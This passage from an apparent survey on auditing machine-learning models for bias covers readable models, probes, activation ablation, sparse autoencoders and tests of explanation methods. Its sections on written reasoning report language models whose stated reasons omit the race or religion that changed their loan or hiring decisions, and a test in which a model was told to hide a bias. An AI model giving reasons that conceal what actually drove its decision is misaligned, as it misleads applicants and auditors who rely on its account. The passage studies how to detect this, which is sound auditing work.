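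Stronger black boxes have since appeared, including tabular foundation models, which are deep networks trained in advance, often on artificial tables. Given a new table, they use its labelled rows as examples and predict the rest without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the October 2026 standings on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. The best explainable boosting machine averaged rank 55 among 99 entries. It was behind the leading foundation models and well-tuned boosted trees but well ahead of the best linear model, which averaged 80.

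Ranks do not show how large the gaps are. On the 38 classification datasets, switching to the best method for each dataset would have cut the explainable boosting machine's error by 22% on average, compared with 19% for LightGBM and 4% for LimiX-2, the leading foundation model. So the readable model performs slightly worse than boosted trees and much worse than the newest networks. The gap is also growing. In *TabArena* (2025), the best explainable boosting machine was 277 points behind a neural network called RealMLP on a chess-style rating scale. By October 2026, eleven methods were more than 420 points ahead of it.

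*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models do worst where many inputs interact but remain competitive on small datasets. A hospital or lender therefore has to compare readable models with more complex ones on its own data. It may also have to try several readable models, because *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which tested 16 methods on 216 datasets, found no stable ranking among them for classification. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity. Foundation models may eventually help with readable models. GAMformer, a foundation model described in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), produces the curves of an additive model in a single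 pass.

### Readable models for images

A single pixel tells a reader little, so a rule list or a sum of curves over pixels would be hard to interpret. Readable image models keep a deep network for the early steps and simplify only the last one.

Prototype networks classify a picture by comparing its parts with parts of training pictures. Rudin describes one that identifies birds. During training, it picks out typical parts of each species, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely some part of the bird resembles each prototype, then adds up the weighted similarities for each species. The user sees which throat or wing the network matched with which prototype, and those matches produced the answer. A heatmap shows only where the evidence was, and Rudin gives an example in which the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look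 almost the same on one picture of a dog.

Rudin reported in 2018 that prototype networks were about as accurate as the deep networks they were built from, but this does not show that they can match today's best image models. Their similarity measure is also opaque, because it compares numbers from the deep layers. A skin-cancer network could match two pictures because of the lesion or the lighting, and the user would see the same pair of pictures either way.

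Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that people have named, then use only those predictions to reach a decision. For a chest X-ray, the concepts might be fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. A doctor who disagrees about the fluid can correct that entry and see whether the decision changes. The networks that auditors test with TCAV can also use information outside the named concepts. The drawback of concept bottleneck models is that developers have to label the concepts in their training images.

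The concept scores can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose a model marks an X-ray as urgent if its fluid score is above 0.9. Two X-rays show the same amount of fluid, but one comes from a portable scanner, which staff use for patients too ill to move. The portable X-ray scores 0.95 and the other scores 0.85. A doctor would read both scores as "fluid present", but the model marks only the first X-ray as urgent, because of the scanner. A patient's sex could leak into the score in the same way. Training both stages together encourages leakage, because any extra information that improves the final prediction lowers the loss.

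Passing on only a yes or no for each concept reduces the leak but discards information about severity. An auditor can check for leakage by testing whether the model's concept scores predict a patient's sex better than doctors' concept labels do.

### Bias that readable models leave hidden

Reading a model shows what it does with its inputs, but not how those inputs are distributed among groups of people or whether the labels were biased, as they were in the care-management algorithm.

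A proxy can be spread over many curves. Suppose a lender's additive model takes one point off the score for each of ten traits that are somewhat more common in one racial group. No single curve looks alarming, but an applicant with all ten traits loses ten points.

When inputs are correlated, a model can also divide their shared effect between them arbitrarily. In the segregated town where postcode always matches race, the formulas 10 × postcode, 10 × race, and 5 × postcode + 5 × race give every resident the same score. All three fit the data equally well, so the weight on race could be 0, 5 or 10 depending on details of the training. The scores would differ only for a newcomer who broke the pattern. Real correlations are weaker, but *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar accuracy can show quite different curves. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding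 or removing an input changes the other curves when the model is retrained. This complicates repairs. Wheezing was also an input to the pneumonia model, so deleting asthma and retraining might shift part of asthma's effect to the wheezing term.

A readable model can still treat groups unequally, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check, an explainable boosting machine for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model shows which data led to each result. None of its 15 inputs was a protected attribute. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the model in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city had trained Smart Check on past investigations, with labels it admitted were open to subjective interpretation. When staff rechecked recent applications, they found that the model had wrongly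 flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones.

The city reweighted the training data, which removed much of this bias. But in a 2023 pilot on live applications, the model was biased in the opposite direction. It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations without being noticeably better at finding applications that deserved one, and the city shelved it that November.

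Outcome audits caught the bias both times. Lighthouse Reports suggested that the model flagged too many people because its cut-off was too low. This was probably the case because over half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports had no comparable explanation for why the bias had reversed, even though the model was a type designed for people to read.

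## Inspecting the inside of a trained network

Deep networks remain the usual choice for images and language, where readable models are hard to build. Nobody can follow their whole computation, but an auditor with white-box access can still look for bias in parts of it. For example, a hiring model may infer an applicant's sex from a CV that doesn't state it, and the auditor can search the model's activations for signs of that inference. The auditor can also change the activations partway through a decision and see whether the output changes.

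### What white-box access adds

Outcome audits and tests that change one word need only the ability to run the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and lists its advantages: auditors can query a model repeatedly, the same test works on any kind of model, and the results reflect how the model would behave in practice. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than handing over the weights.

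*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than query a model and see its outputs. An auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model misbehave, fine-tune it to see what it can do, and inspect its internal activity.

Inspecting a network's internals helps detect bias mainly because it can cover more cues than changing inputs one at a time. Changing the name on a CV shows whether the name affects that decision, but not whether the model inferred race from it or would react the same way to a college or a turn of phrase. If all these cues produce the same pattern of activations, an auditor can look for that pattern instead of testing every cue.

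### Probes

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that predicts some fact from a network's activations. To find out whether a hiring model encodes race, an auditor runs the model on CVs from people whose race is known, records the activations in one layer, and trains a probe to predict race from them. If the probe then predicts race accurately for new CVs, the activations contain information about race.

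That doesn't prove the network uses the information. Suppose a lender's network has a layer with two units. The activation of unit 1 is income plus R, and that of unit 2 is income minus R, where R is 1 for members of one racial group and 0 for everyone else. Here are two applicants with an income of 3, in some suitable unit:

| | R = 0 | R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Unit 2 | 3 | 2 |
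| Probe: unit 1 − unit 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Score if the next layer adds the units | 6 | 6 |
| Score if the next layer doubles unit 1 | 6 | 8 |

The probe identifies race perfectly. If the next layer adds the two units, race cancels out and doesn't affect the score. If the next layer doubles unit 1 and ignores unit 2, race adds two points to the score. The probe gives the same result in both cases because its only input is the layer before that one.

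Unused information of this kind is probably common in language models. They learn to predict all sorts of text, and encoding a person's race or sex helps with some of it, whether or not that information affects a later decision about a loan.

### Changing the activations

A stronger test is to remove the information about race and check whether the output changes. In the lender's network, we can replace each applicant's two activations with their average, so that 4 and 2 become 3 and 3. The probe can then no longer distinguish the two applicants. If the network calculates the score by adding the two units, the scores stay the same. If the score is twice unit 1, the second applicant's score falls from 8 to 6, which shows that the network was using race.

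The general formula for removing a direction u, scaled to length 1, from a list of activations v is

v′ = v − (v · u)u

The term v · u, calculated by multiplying and adding as in TCAV, measures how much of the direction is present. Setting this amount to zero is called ablation. A gentler version sets everyone's amount to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. In the example, both applicants would then have activations of 3.5 and 2.5. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, chose the midpoint because plain ablation damaged some language models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

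Researchers can also steer a network by adding more of a direction to its activations. This shows how the network responds to the change, although real inputs may never produce a change that large.

Removing a direction can also give misleading results. If the examples used to find the race direction also differed in income, the direction will contain some of both, and removing it may change decisions because the network has lost income information that it was using legitimately. An unchanged output is weak evidence that the network ignores race, because the network may store the same information elsewhere or in a form that one direction doesn't capture. The test is most convincing when removing the direction closes a gap between groups and leaves other decisions much the same.

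### Removing gender from a profession classifier

With a probe, someone has to name the attribute in advance. Sparse autoencoders, the second networks that researchers train to separate mixed features, partly avoid this. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations x of one layer as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of the corresponding feature in the current input, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the strengths, so only a few features are active at once. People then read the texts in which a feature is most active and decide what the feature stands for.

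In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this method to repair a biased classifier. They built it on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. Testing the classifier's accuracy on similar data could not have shown which of the two it had learned.

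The team estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's answers, using an approximation based on integrated gradients. This gave a list of 67 features. They read example texts for each, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession (such as features that promote language associated with women), and set those 55 to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

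| Classifier | Correct on profession | Answer matches gender | Correct for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50% of the time. The repaired classifier came close to that and did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although it was retrained on the same skewed biographies. The researchers tried the same with individual neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to remove, accuracy on profession reached only 75.5%.

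This is a good demonstration of finding out why a model is biased and then fixing the cause. The case was favourable, though, because the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves and so knew what an irrelevant feature might look like, and because 67 features are few enough to read in an afternoon or two. The autoencoders also missed 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and any bias in that remainder would not have appeared in any readable feature.

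### Hiring with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks studied bias that no one had deliberately introduced. They took real CVs from the information technology sector, changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant, and asked language models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. In this simple setting, the instructions led the models to treat the groups almost equally.

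The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

The bias was hard to predict. With a description of Meta in the prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, then returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. For that last test, the researchers used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The bias was about as large after the researchers deleted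 the statements about diversity from Meta's description.

The researchers could try removing the bias internally only in the four open-weight models, because the companies behind the others don't give outsiders white-box access. They took the race and gender directions from a separate set of invented scenarios and moved the activations to the midpoint along those directions in every layer. This reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them. The average share of applicants accepted in unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points. On a general knowledge test, three of the models lost about 1 point or less, and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7.

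In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the names on the CVs with membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from a mostly White one in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges. A college is also a sign of prestige and background, so this preference alone doesn't prove that the models had inferred race. But removing a direction learned from unrelated scenarios greatly reduced the gap, which is hard to explain unless race was a large part of the reason.

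### Race in clinical notes

The same general approach was much less successful in medicine. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used existing sparse autoencoders to examine two small Google language models, gemma-2-2B and gemma-2-9B. They trained a probe to predict from the autoencoders' features whether a hospital discharge summary concerned a Black or a White patient. Although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, the single most predictive feature had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

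The feature responded strongly to "African American", as expected, and to some conditions that are more common among Black patients. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Someone reading the examples that activated it most could see these associations without having thought to test for them.

Published labels for features can be unreliable in clinical text. One feature had the label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" because people had studied it in general texts, but in hospital notes it responded to replacement heart valves. Ahsan and Wallace had another language model relabel the features using clinical text.

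To see whether the race feature affected decisions, the researchers steered the models by turning it up and asked whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with a feature for White patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The increases may overstate the effect of race itself, because the race feature also responds to gunshot wounds and arrests, and turning it up may have suggested violence directly.

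Removing the feature worked well on a simple task. When asked to invent a patient with cocaine abuse, the smaller model made the patient Black in 88% of cases. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%.

The harder tasks used real notes or detailed medical scenarios. Ahsan and Wallace changed only the patient's stated race and asked, for example, whether the patient was at risk of uterine fibroids. Race shifted the answers in all five combinations of task and model. The largest shift was 0.51 in the log odds of "yes", enough to raise a 50% probability to 62%. They then removed every feature they had identified as related to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. This did not change the gap between Black and White patients in three of the five combinations, and narrowed it by only 0.05 and 0.03 in the other two. Removing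 race features from five layers at once worked no better. A sentence instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race worked in four of the five combinations but overcorrected in the fifth.

Changing a few words in the notes had already shown that race affected these models, but anyone who relied on removal alone would have concluded that it had little effect.

In hiring, instructions failed and removal worked, while in medicine the result was roughly the reverse. The difference in method may explain this. Karvonen and Marks changed every layer, using directions computed from the average activations of each group. Ahsan and Wallace removed only a handful of features, which would leave in place any information about race held in the autoencoder's error or in features whose labels don't mention race. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more spread out in realistic clinical tasks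 and mixed up with medical concepts. For example, a feature for gestational hypertension, which is more common among Black patients, carries some information about race, and removing it would make the model worse at medicine. The two studies differ in too many ways to settle which explanation is right.

### The reasons a language model gives

Turpin and colleagues warned in 2023 that a language model's written reasoning, which researchers call its chain of thought, may not reflect how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like an explanation. Anyone can read this reasoning without white-box access.

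The hiring experiments support that warning. Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it interviewed Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 CVs, its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, but neither appeared as a factor in its reasoning. In the belligerence test, the prompt made the models state the patient's race before answering, yet none of the reasoning that followed contained a race-related term.

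Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for such cases. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes concepts that might sway a decision, such as religion or formal writing.
2. For each concept, it writes two versions of many applications, one with the concept and one without it or with its opposite.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
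4. A statistical test counts the pairs in which the decision changed. If the concept had no effect, changes in each direction would be about equally common.
5. Another language model checks whether the reasons for those changed decisions cite the concept. If they do so in 30% of cases or fewer, the search reports an unverbalized bias.

The team tested seven models on job, loan and university applications. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and refused the other, describing the same debt-to-income ratio as acceptable in the first case and too great a concern in the second. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

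Most of the effects were between 2 and 6 points. The gender biases all favoured women, and the racial and ethnic biases all favoured minorities, which agrees with Karvonen and Marks. The search also found biases that the team hadn't specified in advance. QwQ-32B preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages, and two Gemma models preferred loan applications written in a formal tone.

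Individual results deserve less weight than the overall pattern. For about a third of the reported biases, the 95% confidence interval for the effect size includes zero. The rewritten applications may also differ in more than the intended concept, and the team discarded 42% of the candidate concepts because of this problem. However, when the team told a model to apply a bias and hide it, the search found 85% of these secret biases and always got the direction right.

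A model can mention race without disclosing that race influenced its decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models. For one concept related to race, it did so in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But on loan applications, it tended to call such details irrelevant. The search counts such a dismissal as a mention, so it would not report a bias that the model denied but still acted on.

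Training a model to reason at length may not help much either. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with a similar model that lacked this training and found the same number of unverbalized biases in loan decisions. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on problems that a model can't solve without it. Screening a CV is easy by comparison, and a plausible reason for either decision is always available. If race appears as a reason in a model's written reasoning, an auditor should investigate, but its absence is very weak evidence that race played no part.

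Neither the search nor the tests that swap names on CVs needs white-box access. To show that a language model treats groups differently, changing the input is still simpler and usually more reliable than looking inside the model. White-box methods are more useful for finding the cause and for making repairs that still work when the prompt changes.

### Translating activations into text

The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both turned from complete explanations towards more practical work. In the December 2026 update on Anthropic's priorities, Lindsey wrote that directly monitoring a model's activations is becoming more urgent, and that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues for judging methods by how well they do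 on concrete tasks, and cites work at Anthropic in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate activations into ordinary language. The method trains two copies of a language model. The first receives a list of activations and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds, and by the end the reconstructions account for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

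This could be useful for detecting bias because nobody has to name a concept or collect examples of it. For instance, the descriptions reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model could have inferred it from the conversation.

They have also helped to find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people who had written in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker because of subtle, misleading cues. The prompt the team examined mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when they changed this to champagne. The team eventually traced the problem to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages.

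The descriptions can be wrong, however. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so training can reward a description only for how accurately the activation can be reconstructed from it, not for whether it is true. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty may name a king the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right even when the details are false, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. A false detail about someone's race could be a serious problem for an auditor.

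Like a probe, a correct description may contain information that the model represents but doesn't use. The team can test this by editing the description, reconstructing the activations from both versions, and steering the model with the difference between them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse. The steering succeeded only about half the time.

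Anthropic used the descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and supported the findings with independent methods. Cammarata, who favours studying neurons directly, reports that he can interpret most of them in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if this is true, auditors would still have to change a neuron's activation and check whether the decision changes before concluding that the model had used what the neuron represents.

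## Testing whether explanations expose hidden bias

Experiments give much better support for using explanations to confirm a suspected bias than for using them to discover one that nobody has thought of, although supporters of explainable AI often promise both. An auditor who suspects that a skin-cancer classifier relies on rulers can collect photographs with rulers in them and look at the heatmaps. Without that suspicion, the auditor has to notice something odd among thousands of ordinary-looking explanations.

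### What supporters claim

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) sorts the claims in 175 articles on explainable AI and fairness into seven types. One is simply that explanations help achieve fairness. Five are that explanations help people report unfairness, trace its sources, reduce it, judge for themselves whether a system is fair, or put their own idea of fairness into practice. The last is that explanations make a system seem fairer, which can happen whether or not it is.

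The broad claim that explanations ensure fairness is still common. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists fairness among the field's benefits, on the grounds that explanations can uncover bias and so ensure fair decisions. Deck and colleagues point out that counterexamples are easy to find. Comparing results can show, without any explanation, that a model meets a fairness criterion, and a fully transparent model can still be unfair.

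A low importance score for race or sex doesn't prove demographic parity, though some of the articles treat it as proof. In the segregated town from the section on attribution, race had an importance score of 0 even though the lender refused everyone of one race. Importance can also be high when outcomes are equal. Suppose a university admits everyone who scores at least 60 on a test, and one group scores ten points lower because its members can't afford to retake it. If the university ignores group membership, membership has zero importance and the admission rates differ. Adding ten points to that group's scores makes the rates equal but also makes membership important.

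Deck and colleagues also warn that when several models are about equally accurate, a company can deliberately choose the one whose explanations look most innocent. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) similarly argues that post hoc methods with only black-box access cannot reliably certify a model as fair.

The well-known successes don't show how often explanations reveal a bias that nobody knew about. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the snowy photographs themselves, so they already knew about the bias. Heatmaps did lead Lapuschkin and colleagues to an unnoticed tag on horse pictures, but shortcuts that everyone missed can't be reported. To measure how often explanations fail, researchers need to use models with known faults and test readers who haven't been told about them.

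### Planting a shortcut

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built biased models to test whether explanations could warn a user who was unaware of the bias. They imagined an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-rays.

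The team used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five stages of bone age, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. In each task, they altered the training images of one class, such as "pre-puberty" for the hands. They added a hospital tag reading "MGH", added vertical stripes, or blurred the background.

A network might not rely on such a mark, so they measured its reliance with a "spurious score". They took images without the mark that the network had placed in other classes, added the mark, and calculated the fraction that switched to the marked class. For example, if adding the tag switches 90 of 100 X-rays to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every mark and every class.

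They then made heatmaps with plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image. To compare heatmaps, they used a standard measure of visual similarity that gives 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. There were three main comparisons:

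- For *detection*, they compared a shortcut network's heatmap of a marked image with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the mark. A high score is good.
- For *cause for concern*, they compared the heatmaps of a shortcut network and a normal one on unmarked images. A high score is bad, because someone who has only unmarked images would see nothing unusual.
- For *false alarm*, they compared the two networks' heatmaps on marked images. A high score is bad here too, because the normal network then appears to rely on the mark.

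These are the average scores for bone age:

| Method | Tag: detection | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: detection | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

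All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the picture. None did much to highlight the blur, even though the researchers knew exactly where it was. This is a serious weakness because sources of bias such as lighting and camera quality are more like a blur than a tag.

The researchers also tested for false alarms by comparing the normal networks' heatmaps with the ideal one that highlights only the mark. For dog breeds with a tag, plain gradients scored 0.76 for the normal network and only 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag. A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it, and an auditor who trusted the heatmap could reject a sound model. Guided backpropagation had the best detection score for the tag but also the worst false-alarm score. This fits the earlier finding that its heatmaps barely change when the later layers contain random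 numbers. A method that picks out sharp edges will highlight a tag whether or not the network uses it.

Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a named concept, raised fewer false alarms. It revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, but not reliance on the blur. When the team tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the scores of shortcut and normal networks did not differ significantly.

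The other kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. If an engineer looked up a tagged X-ray, many of the most influential images would also be tagged, but she would have to choose a tagged X-ray first. Otherwise the method could even reassure her, because the shortcut networks did better than the normal ones on a common quality check, which counts how many of the most influential images belong to the same class as the image being explained.

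The team also tried a program that cuts images into segments and treats each segment as a possible concept, so nobody has to guess which concepts to test. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

### Whether the evidence supports the conclusion

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal a shortcut the reader doesn't know about. Their cause-for-concern scores are an odd basis for this conclusion. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on their own scale, so the heatmaps of shortcut and normal networks looked quite different on unmarked images. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.75, clearly fits the conclusion.

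A difference in heatmaps does not necessarily indicate a shortcut, though, because two normal networks that start training from different random weights may also produce different heatmaps. The team trained five networks of each kind but did not report how similar the normal ones were to each other, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the shortcut. An engineer checking a single model also has no normal version to compare it with. The conclusion is probably right in practice, but tests with people provide better evidence for it.

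The team asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to assess dog-breed classifiers. Each rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group heard about the possible shortcuts in advance and the other didn't. The medians were:

| What participants saw | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: shortcut model | Warned: normal model | Warned: shortcut model |
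|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the shortcut model 3 instead of 4, while people who saw only predictions gave both models a 4. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, the explanations seem to have caused some doubt, but not rejection. The only group whose median fell below 3 had both a warning and TCAV. A middling rating would be useful if it led an organisation to do more testing, but useless if the organisation deployed every model that nobody had firmly rejected.

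One-point differences in this table deserve caution, although the researchers report that the lower ratings are statistically significant. Among people who were warned and saw only predictions, the median rating was higher for the shortcut model than for the normal one, which is hard to explain except as chance.

### The reply

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, disputed both the measures and the conclusion. They used simple computer-generated pictures of shapes and replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each of three shortcuts (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind. From single explanations of the other 60 networks, it then predicted whether the network relied on the shortcut.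 Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Explanation | Accuracy, flat shapes | Accuracy, 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On the 3D shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even when given heatmaps of unmarked images from classes unrelated to the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues say these heatmaps contain no obvious signal a person could use.

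Cardozo and colleagues also tested the cause-for-concern measure on artificial heatmaps. Ideal heatmaps scored 0.991 and pure noise scored 0.996, so the measure could not distinguish a perfect method from a worthless one. This criticism may apply less to the original experiment. Adebayo and colleagues found a similarity below 0.001 between random images, so the near-perfect scores probably come from how Cardozo and colleagues produced or scaled their heatmaps.

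The two papers address different questions, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues ask whether a person can notice a fault by looking at explanations, while Cardozo and colleagues ask whether the explanations contain any trace of it and accept that people often cannot see that trace.

Their classifier was also trained on 140 networks labelled by whether they relied on the shortcut, and no auditor would have those labels. Anyone who can train 70 networks to rely on a particular shortcut already knows what it is, so in that sense the classifier was also confirming a suspicion. The result would be much more useful if a classifier trained only on squares and stripes could recognise networks that rely on noise. Real X-rays are also far messier than coloured shapes.

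Other tests from the same period gave results similar to the original study's. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Yilun Zhou and colleagues (2021) also found heatmaps ineffective for marks that people can't see, and work on text by Bastings and colleagues (2021) found that success depends on the task and the shortcut. More recent methods try to automate guessing the possible biases, such as the search by Arcuschin and colleagues, in which a language model proposed them. That approach suits written applications better than medical scans, because software can easily add or remove one detail in text.

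### Race in medical images

Explanations can fail even when researchers know what they are looking for. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. The networks' AUC (guessing gives 0.5) was 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. They also did well on data from other hospitals.

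The team then tried to find out how the networks reached this result. They checked whether other facts about the patients could explain it, and they degraded the images to see what information the networks needed.

| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64–0.65 |
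| Chest X-rays of at least 160 × 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| X-rays with the areas highlighted by heatmaps covered | 0.67 or more |

They also used filters to separate coarse shapes from fine texture. A low-pass filter keeps the coarse shapes, and a smaller filter diameter leaves less detail. The networks' performance fell substantially only at a diameter of about ten, when the images were badly degraded. A high-pass filter keeps the texture and removes more of the coarse shapes as its diameter grows. The networks still did well at a diameter of 100, when people could no longer make out any anatomy. So both the coarse shapes and the fine texture carry information about race.

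The team also could not trace the information to any one part of the image. They divided the X-rays into a grid of nine squares, and removing any one square made little difference. In most cases, a single square worked almost as well as the whole image. Networks could identify race from the lungs alone and from everything except the lungs, though less well than from the complete image. When the team removed the brightest pixels, which show bone, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95.

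A heatmap can only show locations, so it is poorly suited to detecting a signal spread across nearly the whole image. Covering the highlighted areas lowered the AUC, which means the heatmaps were at least partly right. But the networks still performed well above chance using the rest of the image, and as of 2022 Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any image feature that explained the result.

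Results for other data have been weaker. Gichoya and colleagues cite a study by Jabbour and colleagues that reached an AUC of only 0.66 for race on 1,296 patients' chest X-rays, and they suspect that this resulted from its training method. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Its networks predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but their race predictions were less accurate and did not transfer well. The race predictions seemed to depend on confounders, meaning other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data. The confounders that Gichoya and colleagues tested are too weak to explain the X-ray result, but the team accepts that a combination of these and others could be partly responsible.

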